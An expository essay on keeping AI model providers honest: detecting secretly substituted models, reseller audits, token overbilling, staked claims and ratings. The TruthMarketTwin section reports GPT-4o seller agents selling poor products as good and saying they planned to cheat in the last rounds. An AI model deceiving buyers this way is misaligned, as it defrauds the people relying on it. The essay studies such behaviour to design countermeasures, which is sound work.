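Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the obvious ways to detect model substitution and found most of them weak. Classifiers they trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of its own 8-bit version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, because models rarely report their own size or precision correctly, and a hidden instruction can make them give another model's name.

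Small differences between versions of a model are hard to detect with benchmarks. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. By a standard calculation, an auditor would need to ask each version about 250,000 randomly chosen questions to detect that gap reliably. A gap that small may not matter to the user, but the AIME results suggest that low precision does more damage on long mathematical problems, so an auditor should test on those. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) similarly found that how well it could detect a drop from 16-bit to 4-bit precision depended on the model and the question.

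Substitution is harder to detect when a provider uses a different model for only some of its answers. Cai and colleagues compared samples of text from the provider with samples from the genuine model. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. The probabilities a model assigns to each token reveal more than the text does, but many providers don't publish them, and they vary somewhat with hardware and software even when providers are honest. If providers adopted secure hardware that attests to what it is running, customers could verify which model they were getting.

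Tests from 2026 are much better. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask for obscure numerical facts that the genuine model answers consistently, even when it is wrong. Other models are less likely to repeat the same mistakes. The auditor first measures how often the genuine model contradicts its own recorded answers (4.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6), then flags a seller whose answers differ from the record too often for chance to explain. The test caught all 155 substitutions by cheaper or similarly priced models and raised no false alarms in 16 checks. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, cost about $0.67.

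In simulations of mixing, two rounds of this test caught 95% of cheats once a budget model answered between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of the same class, that share had to be between 22% and 55%.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for smaller amounts of mixing that works when the auditor can run the claimed model. It scores how improbable each answer is under that model. If an honest provider uses unusual settings, all the scores shift a little, while a substitute model produces a few extreme scores. The test corrects for the shared shift and counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. Two older tests, adjusted to allow for the same range of settings an honest provider might use, detected none of the substitutions in the cases where the researchers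 compared them.

However, when an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform replaced 10% of a newer one's answers under ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests.

### Audits of resellers

Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer access. Researchers had used these APIs in 187 academic papers.

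The team audited 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial where the team knew the true models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

The Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints at all three services passed the identity test, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

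Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. Another, sold as Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed with the genuine model's recorded answers 48% of the time. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

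A flag means that the answers differ from the genuine model's. A substituted model could cause this difference, but so could hidden instructions or other changes. These figures are also weak evidence about established companies. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, so they had little reputation to lose.

### Moonshot's comparison of vendors

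Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and sells access to them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each company selling a Kimi model and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It scores how closely the two services match in which requests they call tools on, and reports how many of the vendor's tool calls fit the required format.

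In November 2025, Moonshot's own Kimi K2 Thinking service scored only about 76% for similarity when tested against itself, because the model's output is partly random. Moonshot therefore set the passing mark at 73%. Two of the 11 outside vendors scored below that, at 72.2% and 68.1%. The share of correctly formatted calls ranged from 83% to 100%.

A vendor can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In the results for another version, Kimi K2 0905, all 1,042 tool calls from the vendor Groq had the right format, but its similarity score was 69.5%, below the 80% needed to pass. An operator that checked only the format would have ranked Groq among the best vendors.

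A provider can score low without cheating. Four vendors of K2 0905 formatted about 72% of their calls correctly, but two standard open-source programs for running models did little better, at 73% and 76%. The vendors may have installed that software without the adjustments Moonshot recommends. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of vLLM, one of the two programs, traced poor Kimi results to the templates that turn a conversation into model input.

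Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader successor that checks that vendors enforce the right settings and adds tests of images, long mathematical answers and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so it can't run every few minutes. Moonshot plans a public ranking, which should give vendors a reason to fix honest mistakes. But Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, so an independent auditor should be able to repeat the tests.

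### Routing by measured quality

A published score affects a provider's income only if buyers or routers use it. In October 2025, OpenRouter introduced an option called Exacto, which sent requests only to a hand-picked set of providers with better tool-calling accuracy. Exacto raised scores on two tool-use benchmarks by 10% to 20% compared with default routing, according to *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026).

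The automatic version, which OpenRouter switched on by default in March 2026, re-evaluates providers about every five minutes using their speed, their record on tool calls and benchmark results. For requests that involve tools, these measures replace price as the main basis for ranking, unless the user opts out. OpenRouter also publishes the benchmark scores.

This means that the rival in the earlier example loses traffic if its cheaper model makes more mistakes with tools, even though it charges 45 cents instead of 50. Measuring real requests also adds information, since OpenRouter found that tool-calling accuracy differed more between providers in actual use than standard benchmarks suggested. OpenRouter also counts how often customers block a provider, which helps with faults that automatic checks miss. Neither signal detects a well-formatted wrong answer that nobody notices.

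### Billing for tokens

A provider can overcharge without changing the model or the answer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the user, who sees the same word either way, can't tell which tokens the model generated. At $10 per million tokens, a million such answers should cost $20, but the provider collects $40.

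Price competition strengthens the incentive to overstate token counts. A provider that doubles the token counts it reports can halve its advertised price per token and still collect the same amount for each answer. A router that ranks providers by price per token would send it more traffic, although customers would save nothing.

Charging by the character removes the provider's incentive to misreport how its model split the output into tokens. If "Dam" as one token were priced differently from "D", "a" and "m" as three, the provider would report whichever split brought in more money, regardless of which one the model produced. The price of each token must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among rules that add up a price for each token, only rules of this kind remove the incentive to misreport.

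If tokens average four characters, a price of $10 per million tokens converts to $2.50 per million characters. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it into tokens, so a million answers of "Damascus" cost $20. The provider's profit varies because its costs still depend on tokens. It can lose money on text with few characters per token, which is common in some languages other than English. In experiments with a small Llama model, more than 92% of answers remained profitable.

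A provider could instead publish the probability of each token, so that users can challenge implausible ways of splitting the text into tokens. Finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but in tests with highly random output, a provider using a simple method could still overcharge users by up to 11.2%. The overcharge fell to 0.28% when the provider's stated settings ruled out more of the unlikely tokens.

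Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. It also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because users pay for characters they can't count. And a provider earns as much per character from a substitute model as from the genuine one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes auditing by verifiable computation, in which a provider proves that it ran the stated program. It shows that token overbilling can be treated as a special case of substitution, so one audit could cover both.

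### Paying for the second-best service

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, design a scheme that limits both kinds of cheating without inspecting the provider's computers. One user has a long series of requests and a fixed list of providers, each with a public price per token. A provider can secretly run a cheaper model, pad its bill, or do both. The user scores every answer and tracks its value minus the bill. In the paper, a provider counts as honest only if it spends the full price it charges on running the model, so an honest provider makes no profit.

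The scheme starts with an exploration phase, in which the user sends each provider the same number of requests and calculates the average net value received from each. With a million requests and the settings in the paper's simulation, each provider gets about 4,000 in this phase.

In the exploitation phase, the user picks the best provider and tells it the runner-up's average. The winner gets most of the remaining requests as long as its running average stays close to that figure. In the two-provider example, with each provider charging its cost, an honest A gives the user $5 of net value per task, and B gives $4. A wins but has to deliver only $4, so it can skimp or pad its bills by $1 per task.

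Two "blind trust" phases follow, in which the user pays every bill without checking the work. Providers are expected to do the least work and bill the maximum, so these requests act as bonuses. In the first phase, the winner gets 4,000 requests if it met its target. The user can't enforce the running average during the first 4,000 requests of exploitation because it is too noisy, so without this bonus a winner could gain by cheating on all of them and accepting dismissal. Each losing provider also gets 4,000 requests.

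The last phase rewards honesty during exploration. Each provider receives

B × (3 + 2u / pL)

more requests, where B is the number it received in exploration, u is the average net value it gave the user then, p is its price per token, and L is the longest possible answer in tokens. A blind-trust request earns the provider pL, because it bills for L tokens and spends nothing. The part of the bonus that depends on u is therefore worth 2u for each exploration request.

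Each dollar of net value that a provider delivers during exploration earns it two dollars later. Padding a bill by $1 therefore gains the provider $1 but loses it $2 later. Running a cheaper model to save $1 also loses it at least $2 if, as the paper assumes, the cheaper model's answer is worth at least $1 less than an answer of the same length from the better model.

### Why the user gets only second-best value

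Cao and colleagues prove that the strategy described above is close to dominant. A provider may gain by departing from it, but the gain per request shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows. The user's average net value approaches what an honest runner-up would have provided.

They also prove that no scheme with this approximate incentive property can guarantee the user any fixed share of the gap between the best provider and the runner-up. The user's only threat is to leave for B, which is worth $4, so A can always act like a slightly worse provider that can deliver only $4.10. To persuade A to reveal its full ability, the user would have to reward it with extra business. They construct many possible versions of the best provider and show that rewarding them all enough would take more requests than the user has. The user also ended up with $4 under payment by result, again because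 the winner only has to match what the runner-up offers.

The guarantee is weak for all but very large buyers. Under the simulation's settings, the user's total shortfall over T requests can grow like T^0.7 × log T. At a million requests, that is 0.22 per request times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1.

The simulation gives a better idea of how much value the user loses. Three providers answered a million graph problems, and the best of them could choose among GPT-5 at high effort and two cheaper options. Averaged over its rivals' strategies, this provider gave the user a total value of about 611,000 when it followed the recommended strategy, about a quarter less than the 808,000 it gave when it was honest throughout. However, the recommended strategy was the most profitable of the six that the team tried for that provider.

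The scheme needs a user who can score each answer, which is easy for graph problems and hard for legal advice. It also assumes that providers know how well their models perform and that they don't collude. If provider A paid provider B to do badly during exploration, and B's average fell from $4 to $1, A could keep $4 per task. Providers also have to trust the user to continue into phases where it knowingly pays for bad work. A marketplace operator with many customers could make that promise more credibly than a single user.

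An open registry would also be vulnerable to false identities because, by the paper's formulas, a provider that returned nonsense and billed the maximum for every request would still be paid for about 12,000 of the million requests. The operator would need to verify the providers' identities before starting.

### Recognized tests and later cheating

A provider can defeat an audit by recognizing the test questions and sending them to the genuine model. This is easiest with published benchmarks, such as the half of Moonshot's tool-calling test that is public. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that sends 250 requests asking the model to choose among letters, numbers or colors, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the answers identify them well. But few customers send such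 requests, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller might spot them. If a reseller uses a substitute model for 30% of ordinary requests but recognizes two-thirds of the test questions, the auditor sees a substitution rate of only 10%.

Fang and colleagues reduce this risk by generating new questions privately and rewording them. They still caught every substitution they tried when using four alternative formats, but they acknowledge that the method doesn't protect against a provider that can recognize every test question.

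A better answer is to test real traffic. *API-TAIL* needs only one answer to each prompt, and it drew some of its prompts from real conversations. An operator could therefore score answers that users have already bought, and the provider would have no separate test to recognize. The operator would need a copy of the claimed model, so this method suits open-weight models, and users would have to let the operator read their requests. The exploitation phase in Cao's scheme also avoids a separate test, because every request counts towards the average.

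Testing real traffic also helps when a provider passes an audit and then cuts quality. If an operator can't test real traffic, it can repeat audits at random times. Auditing GPT-6 Astra weekly at $0.67 per audit would cost about $35 a year, which an operator can afford. But the threat of losing future traffic won't deter a provider that is about to close. Zhang and colleagues found 17 services, four of which had shut down by the time they finished writing.

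Fines could deter such providers if the operator can collect them, but their size must allow for errors in the tests. Suppose a provider saves $1,000 between audits by cheating, and each audit catches 70% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest providers. The fine must exceed about $1,540 to make honesty more profitable than cheating, and an honest provider then loses $77 per audit on average. If the operator fines only providers that fail two audits in a row, and the errors are independent, the minimum fine rises to about $4,100 per pair of audits, but an honest provider's average loss falls to about $5 per audit.

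An honest provider whose settings cause a false alarm will fail every retest. *API-TAIL* found that the model developer's own endpoint discouraged repeated words, and that the endpoint passed the audit only because the audit allowed for such settings. Miao and colleagues also found that small configuration changes could make some genuine models fail. An operator should therefore require providers to state their settings in the listing, and test each provider against the genuine model running with the same settings.

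## Staked claims: sellers who forfeit money when a claim is false

An operator that audits providers has to pay for the tests, decide what to test, and collect the fines. Staked claims shift much of that work to buyers. A provider deposits money to back one claim in its listing, and a buyer who shows the claim is false gets the deposit.

*Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem* (Van Alstyne, 2023) calls this arrangement a truth warrant and proposes it for social media and political advertising. The speaker picks a factual claim and puts down a stake for a limited time. Anyone who disputes the claim pays a modest fee to cover the cost of a ruling by a jury of other users. If the jury finds the claim false, the challenger receives the stake. The speaker gets it back if the jury finds the claim true or if nobody challenges it. Opinions can't carry a stake, so praise in a listing would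 appear without one.

A provider that stakes money on a claim loses little beyond the use of that money for a while if the claim is true, but may lose the whole stake if it is false. Providers that know their claims are true should therefore be more willing to stake money on them, just as the maker of a reliable product can afford to offer a guarantee. Once honest providers usually stake their claims, there is reason to suspect a provider that refuses.

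### When lying stops paying

Suppose a lie adds G to a provider's profit, the stake is S, and a false claim meets a successful challenge with probability q. The provider then gains G from the lie and loses qS on average. Honesty is more profitable when:

qS > G

The threat works only if buyers are willing to challenge claims. A buyer will challenge a claim if the stake times the probability the buyer assigns to the claim being false exceeds the fee.

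TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market that Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, uses convenient numbers. A good product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A poor one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller that advertises a good product can stake $8 on the claim, and a challenge costs $1. For each sale:

seller's profit = price − production cost − stake lost

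buyer's gain = value − price + stake won − fee

| | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good product, honest listing | 8 − 4 = $4 | 12 − 8 = $4 |
| Poor product, honest listing | 3 − 2 = $1 | 4 − 3 = $1 |
| Poor product sold as good, no challenge | 8 − 2 = $6 | 4 − 8 = −$4 |
| Poor product sold as good, successful challenge | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 | 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = $3 |

The seller earns $2 more by lying than by selling a good product honestly. Lying stops being profitable once the chance of a successful challenge is above 25%. A cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging, and an unsure buyer should challenge if the claim has more than a 12.5% chance of being false.

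The 25% figure assumes that the seller could have made the good product. A seller that can make only the poor one gains $5 by lying, so the chance of a successful challenge must reach 62.5% to deter it. The threshold also rises when the seller's production budget is tight. A seller in the simulation has $18 a round, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. Selling nine poor products as good is more profitable than selling four good ones unless the chance of a successful challenge exceeds about 53%.

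The stake has to be much larger when buyers rarely discover that a claim is false. If one false claim in ten leads to a successful challenge, the stake must exceed $20 to deter a lie that earns the seller $2, and $50 to deter one that earns $5. As that chance approaches zero, the required stake grows beyond what any seller can afford.

A different problem arises when buyers can't see a service's quality without paying for an inspection. If buyers believed every seller was honest, none would pay for an inspection, and lying would be profitable again. With the simulation's numbers, such a market settles where one staked claim in eight is false and buyers challenge one purchase in four. Doubling the stake halves both figures, but no stake eliminates false claims entirely.

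Because staking is voluntary, a seller can also lie without a stake. If buyers believe the claim anyway, the seller keeps its $6 and no one can challenge the claim. Lei and colleagues prove that honesty is stable if buyers refuse any product advertised as good without a stake. Honest sellers then stake their claims because they couldn't sell otherwise. Language models may not be this strict, since an empty superlative attracted Wang's small models about as well as a checkable specification did. An operator could help by removing unstaked claims from what the selecting agent reads, or by ranking staked listings first.

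### An experiment with human buyers

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of staked claims with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised product sales. The team's working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes the design. Half the participants shopped in a market with seller ratings, and the other half in one that also had stakes. Each participant played up to seven rounds and could buy up to three of seven products per round.

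Seven programs played the sellers, each following its own script. One was always honest and staked every claim, one always cheated, and one cheated only in the last round. Any of them could shed a bad rating by changing its brand name at no cost. An "oracle" with access to each product's true quality settled the challenges.

Adding a stake raised a product's sales by 0.31 units a round, while each extra point of net rating (thumbs up minus thumbs down) raised them by 0.16. The working paper concludes that stakes are nearly twice as effective as ratings, but this compares a whole stake with a single rating point, and two more thumbs up would have raised sales by about as much. The results are more impressive for sellers with no record, because staked products made their first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner in a seven-round game.

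Buyers were nevertheless worse off in the market with stakes. A staked product cost 12 instead of 10, but buyers had the same budgets, so total sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers also lost their fees by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the stake. Still, buyers were willing to pay 20% more, which suggests that they valued the assurance.

The experiment reveals much less about whether stakes make sellers honest. The working paper reports fewer false claims in the market with stakes, but the draft hasn't yet tested the difference statistically. In any case, a scripted seller can't decide to stop lying because it fears losing its stake. (Lei and colleagues describe these sellers as language models, but the working paper lists only the scripts.)

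The stake of 8 was also smaller than the team's own formula requires. For a caught liar to lose money, the stake must exceed the price minus the cost of the poor product, which was 12 − 2 = 10. A caught liar therefore still made a profit of 2. A seller that could make the good product would have earned more, 6, from an honest staked sale, but a seller that couldn't make it could still gain by lying.

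The evidence that stakes change what people claim is better for news stories. *Truth warrants*, a doctoral dissertation at Boston University, reports three large studies in which social media users could accept financial responsibility for what they shared. Having this option improved the quality of the news they shared.

### Language models on both sides

In TruthMarketTwin, GPT-4o agents played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times. GPT-4o is a 2024 model that is far behind current ones.

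| Average per run | Ratings alone | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Stakes cut the share of fraudulent sales from about 13% to 3%, and both buyers and sellers gained. In the market with ratings alone, all the sellers told the researchers they planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. A stake works as well in the last round as in the first, because the penalty doesn't depend on future sales.

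But GPT-4o was much more honest than its incentives required. The buyers bought everything, so bad ratings didn't reduce a dishonest seller's sales. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller interested only in profit would have lied about every product under ratings alone. With stakes available, it would have told the same lies without staking them. Stakes might therefore help less, or not at all, with a newer model that pursues profit more consistently, unless the buyers also become more careful.

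The simulation's conditions also favored buyers, who learned the true quality after every purchase and won every challenge to a false claim. Many real claims are harder to check.

Lei and colleagues then put the sellers under financial pressure by sending them messages about rising platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis. With ratings alone, sellers made 7 to 10 fraudulent sales per run in all three cases. Adding stakes reduced this to zero with rising fees and one with the debt crisis, but only from about 10 to 8 in the price war. Sellers' profits and buyers' gains were higher with stakes in every case.

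These results are hard to apply to real financial distress. The platform still fixed all the prices, so the "price war" changed what the sellers read but not what they could earn. With ratings alone, sellers under pressure also committed much less fraud than sellers in the earlier runs without pressure, where the figure was 46. Only the sellers under pressure could exchange messages, which may explain the difference.

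### Audited advertising auctions

A seller doesn't forfeit a stake on a claim when an advertisement is accurate but harmful. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalties for the harm itself. After an advertising auction, the auctioneer audits advertisers to learn how much their ads harm people outside the auction, and charges them accordingly. A false claim is therefore penalized only if it does harm. Advertisers don't report the harm or deposit anything in advance, and buyers don't have to file challenges.

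In one version, only advertisers that win a slot face a penalty. Each advertiser's best bid is then the value of the slot to it minus its expected penalty. Parker and colleagues prove that a VCG auction selects the ads with the highest total value to advertisers and everyone else if the expected penalty equals the harm and the auctioneer also pays advertisers whose ads benefit other people. In the headphone auction, a click is worth $5 to the fraudster and costs shoppers an average of $5. With an expected penalty of $5 a click, the fraudster would bid nothing and the honest shop would win. If the auctioneer audited one advertisement in ten, the penalty would have to be $50 a click.

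In the other version, every advertiser that enters the auction may have to pay the penalty, whether or not it wins. The penalty doesn't depend on the bid, so it affects whether an advertiser enters but not how much it bids. Parker and colleagues prove that an auction that is truthful without audits stays truthful among the advertisers that enter. An operator could therefore add these audits to an existing auction without redesigning it.

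One estimate values audits of political ads on one large platform at $1 million to $10 million a month. It is based on 11,853 posts from X that users had annotated with Community Notes, which flag misleading content. Likes, replies, reposts and clicks served as a measure of a post's value to an advertiser, and the notes served as a measure of harm. Two earlier studies of what online ads cost users supplied a rough dollar value for that harm.

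In simulated auctions of these posts, audits added $20 of value per advertisement when all entrants faced penalties, and $52 when only winners did. Multiplying by the 89,000 political ads a month that researchers counted on Facebook in 2018 gives $1.8 million and $4.6 million a month. With a higher value for harm, the same method gives $38 million and $55 million. Most of the posts probably weren't ads, and the simulation left out the cost of auditing. Parker and colleagues call the estimate illustrative, and it shouldn't influence the decision whether to build such a system.

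The proofs also assume that the auctioneer wants to reduce harm. According to Meta's documents, the company limited how much revenue its fraud team could cost it, and an auctioneer that did this would have little reason to audit carefully. Truth warrants avoid this particular conflict by rewarding the challenger for finding a lie.

### Who settles a dispute

Stakes work only if someone can decide whether a claim was false. The experiment with human buyers and TruthMarketTwin both assumed perfect rulings, so neither tested this part of the design.

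Van Alstyne replies that courts already rule on disputed facts without being certain, using standards such as "more likely than not". The losing side is more likely to accept a ruling if it agreed to the procedure beforehand. Van Alstyne would have one body define what counts as false, random juries apply the definition, and the platform enforce the verdicts, so that nobody judges a case in which they have a stake. Meituan, a Chinese delivery service, and Idle Fish, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, already use juries of this kind, made up of users, to settle complaints.

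A human jury would be too slow and expensive for a dispute over a weather lookup that costs a fraction of a cent. An agent marketplace could instead have a program replay the disputed call and check the result, and keep juries for disputes over larger sums. A language-model judge would be cheaper than a jury, but sales copy might bias its rulings.

The judge's error rate limits how large a stake can safely be. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, a malicious challenge to an honest provider wins a tenth of the stake on average. With an $8 stake, that is 80 cents, less than the $1 fee. But when buyers rarely discover lies, the stake must be $20, so a malicious challenge wins $2 on average and becomes profitable. Raising the fee to $3 stops these challenges, and a buyer with good evidence will still pay it. However, a buyer who only suspects a lie becomes less likely to challenge,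 and the honest provider still loses $2 on average per challenge.

### Vague claims

A provider might stake money on a claim that is misleading but not strictly false. In an earlier draft of the same article, Van Alstyne (2022) suggests returning half the stake for a half-true claim, using the sliding scales that fact-checkers already apply to politicians. Van Alstyne also argues that every useful rule has borderline cases, so the proposal should be compared with how platforms handle such claims now. That answer is reasonable for political speech, where nobody can dictate the wording, but a registry can do better by accepting stakes only on standard claims, each with a stated test.

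One failure can't disprove a claimed success rate, so a provider could stake money on the claim that at least 85 of its next 100 tasks will succeed. In the two-provider example, A succeeds 90% of the time and would miss that target in about 4% of batches, while B, at 60%, would almost always miss it. If both claim 90% in the original auction, B wins and makes $2 a task, or $200 per batch. Forfeiting a $250 stake would turn that into a loss of about $50. The same stake would cost A about $10 per batch on average, out of the $100 it earns when both are honest.

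### Rich liars and poor honest sellers

A rich company may be willing to lose its stake repeatedly. Van Alstyne gives the example of a fossil-fuel company that denies human-caused global warming and whose profits far exceed any ordinary stake. The proposed remedy is to raise the stake each time the company loses a challenge, until lying is unprofitable. This works for a well-known company, but a provider that can create false identities can start again at the lowest stake. The operator could raise the stake for everyone who makes the same claim, but that would tie up more of honest providers' money.

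A stake can also make a lie more profitable. *100 guaranteed not a guarantee putting a price on truth*, a commentary from the US think tank American Enterprise Institute, points out that listeners may believe a false claim more readily if it is staked, until somebody challenges it. In the experiment with human buyers, staking a claim raised the price from 10 to 12, so an unchallenged lie earned 10 instead of 8. An operator that bases the stake on the profit from unstaked lies will set it too low.

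Honest providers may lack the money to stake, just as they may lack the money for the deposits that payment by result requires. Van Alstyne would let people stake followers or reputation points instead. This helps an established provider that is short of cash, but not a new one that has no followers or reputation points to stake.

Unreliable audits make the problem worse. In an example from Parker and colleagues, a small advertiser with a beneficial message values a slot at $1, and a large one whose ad does harm values it at $2. The auctioneer audits a tenth of winners, penalizing the good advertiser in 40% of its audits and the harmful one in 50%. The good advertiser leaves once the penalty exceeds $25, but the harmful one stays until it exceeds $40, so a penalty of $30 removes only the good one. To drive out the harmful advertiser first, the auctioneer would have to penalize it more than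 twice as often as the good one when auditing them.

### Challenges by the liar's friends

The fee discourages groundless challenges by rivals, but it doesn't stop a dishonest provider from arranging a challenge to its own claim. Van Alstyne's version lets any third party challenge a claim and pays the stake to the winner. The provider could collect money from many buyers, then have an accomplice file the first challenge and recover the stake, losing only the fee.

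An operator can prevent this by holding a separate stake for each sale and paying it only to the buyer in that sale, as TruthMarketTwin does. This ties up more of an honest provider's money, because a provider with a thousand recent sales needs a thousand stakes. Alternatively, the operator can keep part of every forfeited stake, which costs honest providers less. That part must be large enough to deter the lie by itself, because the accomplice returns the rest to the provider.

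## eBay and Amazon: ratings as the reason to be honest

With ratings, a dishonest provider loses future business, so honest providers don't have to tie up money in a stake. eBay and Amazon have relied on ratings for more than twenty years, long enough for economists to measure how much a good record is worth and study how sellers fake one.

### When future sales outweigh a lie

Suppose lying about one job adds G to a provider's profit. With probability q the buyer notices and reports the lie, and the report costs the provider L on every later job. After each job there is a probability d that another follows, so the expected number of later jobs is d + d² + d³ + …, which equals d / (1 − d). Honesty is more profitable when:

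G < q × L × d / (1 − d)

Lowering d slightly accounts for later profits being worth less than immediate ones. A provider that gets away with a lie faces the same choice at the next job, so if a single lie is unprofitable, repeated lying is too.

In the two-provider example with a flat payment of $5, provider A earns $1 by working carefully and $3 by secretly doing B's cheaper version of the work, so G is $2. If a report ends A's business, L is $1.

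| Chance of another job after each one | Later jobs on average | Honesty pays if the chance of a report exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 2% |
| 90% | 9 | 22% |
| 75% | 3 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | No chance is high enough |

Ratings don't deter a provider that is about to close from doing bad work, because it has no later jobs to lose. If buyers know the closing date, they expect bad work on the last job whatever the provider's record. A good record is then worthless for winning that job, so the provider has no reason to be honest on the job before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. The incentive to be honest therefore depends on uncertainty about when the business will end.

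Bad luck also weakens the incentive to be honest. A's careful work fails 10% of the time and its cheap work fails 40%, so doing cheap work raises the chance of a failure by 30 percentage points. If half of buyers leave ratings, it raises the chance of a bad rating by 15 points. A then stays honest only if it expects more than 13 later jobs. If buyers abandon a provider at its first bad rating, A needs to expect about 40, because bad luck would probably end its business soon even if it worked carefully. Buyers should therefore judge a provider on its average rating over many jobs.

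### The price of a good record

Carl Shapiro showed in 1983 that when high quality costs more to produce, sellers will maintain it only if buyers pay extra for a good record. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured that premium with the help of a co-author, John Swanson, who sold vintage postcards on eBay. Swanson had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned for sale under his own identity and the other under one of seven new ones.

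A pricing error removed two pairs. In the other 198, Swanson's own identity did better 81 times, the new identity did better 58 times, and 59 pairs tied. His own identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Allowing for the unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. Some of that premium may come from customers who already knew Swanson, since people who had previously rated him bid more often on his own identity's lots than on the new identities' lots.

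The premium gives a rough idea of how much cheating it could deter. A seller who keeps a buyer's $15 and ships nothing gains at most that amount. If one report wiped out the seller's reputation, and half of cheated buyers reported, the expected loss would exceed the gain after about 25 later sales. Swanson listed dozens of items a week, so under those assumptions honesty looks more profitable for a dealer like him. But one bad report among 2,000 good ones wouldn't wipe out his reputation, and the experiment can't show how many buyers he could cheat before losing the premium.

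In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new identities and left each one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs, these sellers sold 40% of their lots and new sellers with clean records sold 46%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The researchers suspect that most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay showed only the number of positive ratings minus negative ones beside each listing, and buyers had to click to see more. If a registry shows selecting agents only a single total, L may be close to zero for the same reason.

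### Conduct before leaving

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. Sales grew by an average of 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Over ten weeks at those rates, a seller starting with 100 sales a week would fall to 43 after a negative rating, compared with growing to 163 without one. These data are observational, though, and a seller's loss of interest in the business may cause both the bad rating and the falling sales.

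Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. The condition predicts this, because a seller who already has a negative rating has less to lose. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some had probably decided to cheat before they left, while others may already have been failing. Either way, a buyer who looked at a lifetime score would have learned about the change too late.

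An operator can give recent ratings more weight, which limits how long a provider can benefit from an old record. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) estimates from data on mobile games that this weighting would also lead developers to improve their products substantially more often.

### Silent buyers and kind ones

Ratings work only if dissatisfied buyers report their bad experiences. About half of eBay's buyers left feedback in the early years, and only 1% of the ratings that sellers received were negative. In 2015, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis showed that the missing feedback matters. The median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%. Many buyers with a bad experience left no feedback, and some stopped using eBay, so honest sellers lost business too.

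Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by its total sales instead of its total ratings. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. The first gets 70 positive ratings and one negative, and the second gets 40 positives and no negatives. The usual score puts the second seller ahead, 100% to 98.6%, but the new one puts the first ahead, 70% to 40%. In an experiment on the live site, eBay used this measure in ranking search results for some buyers, and those buyers were more likely to come back.

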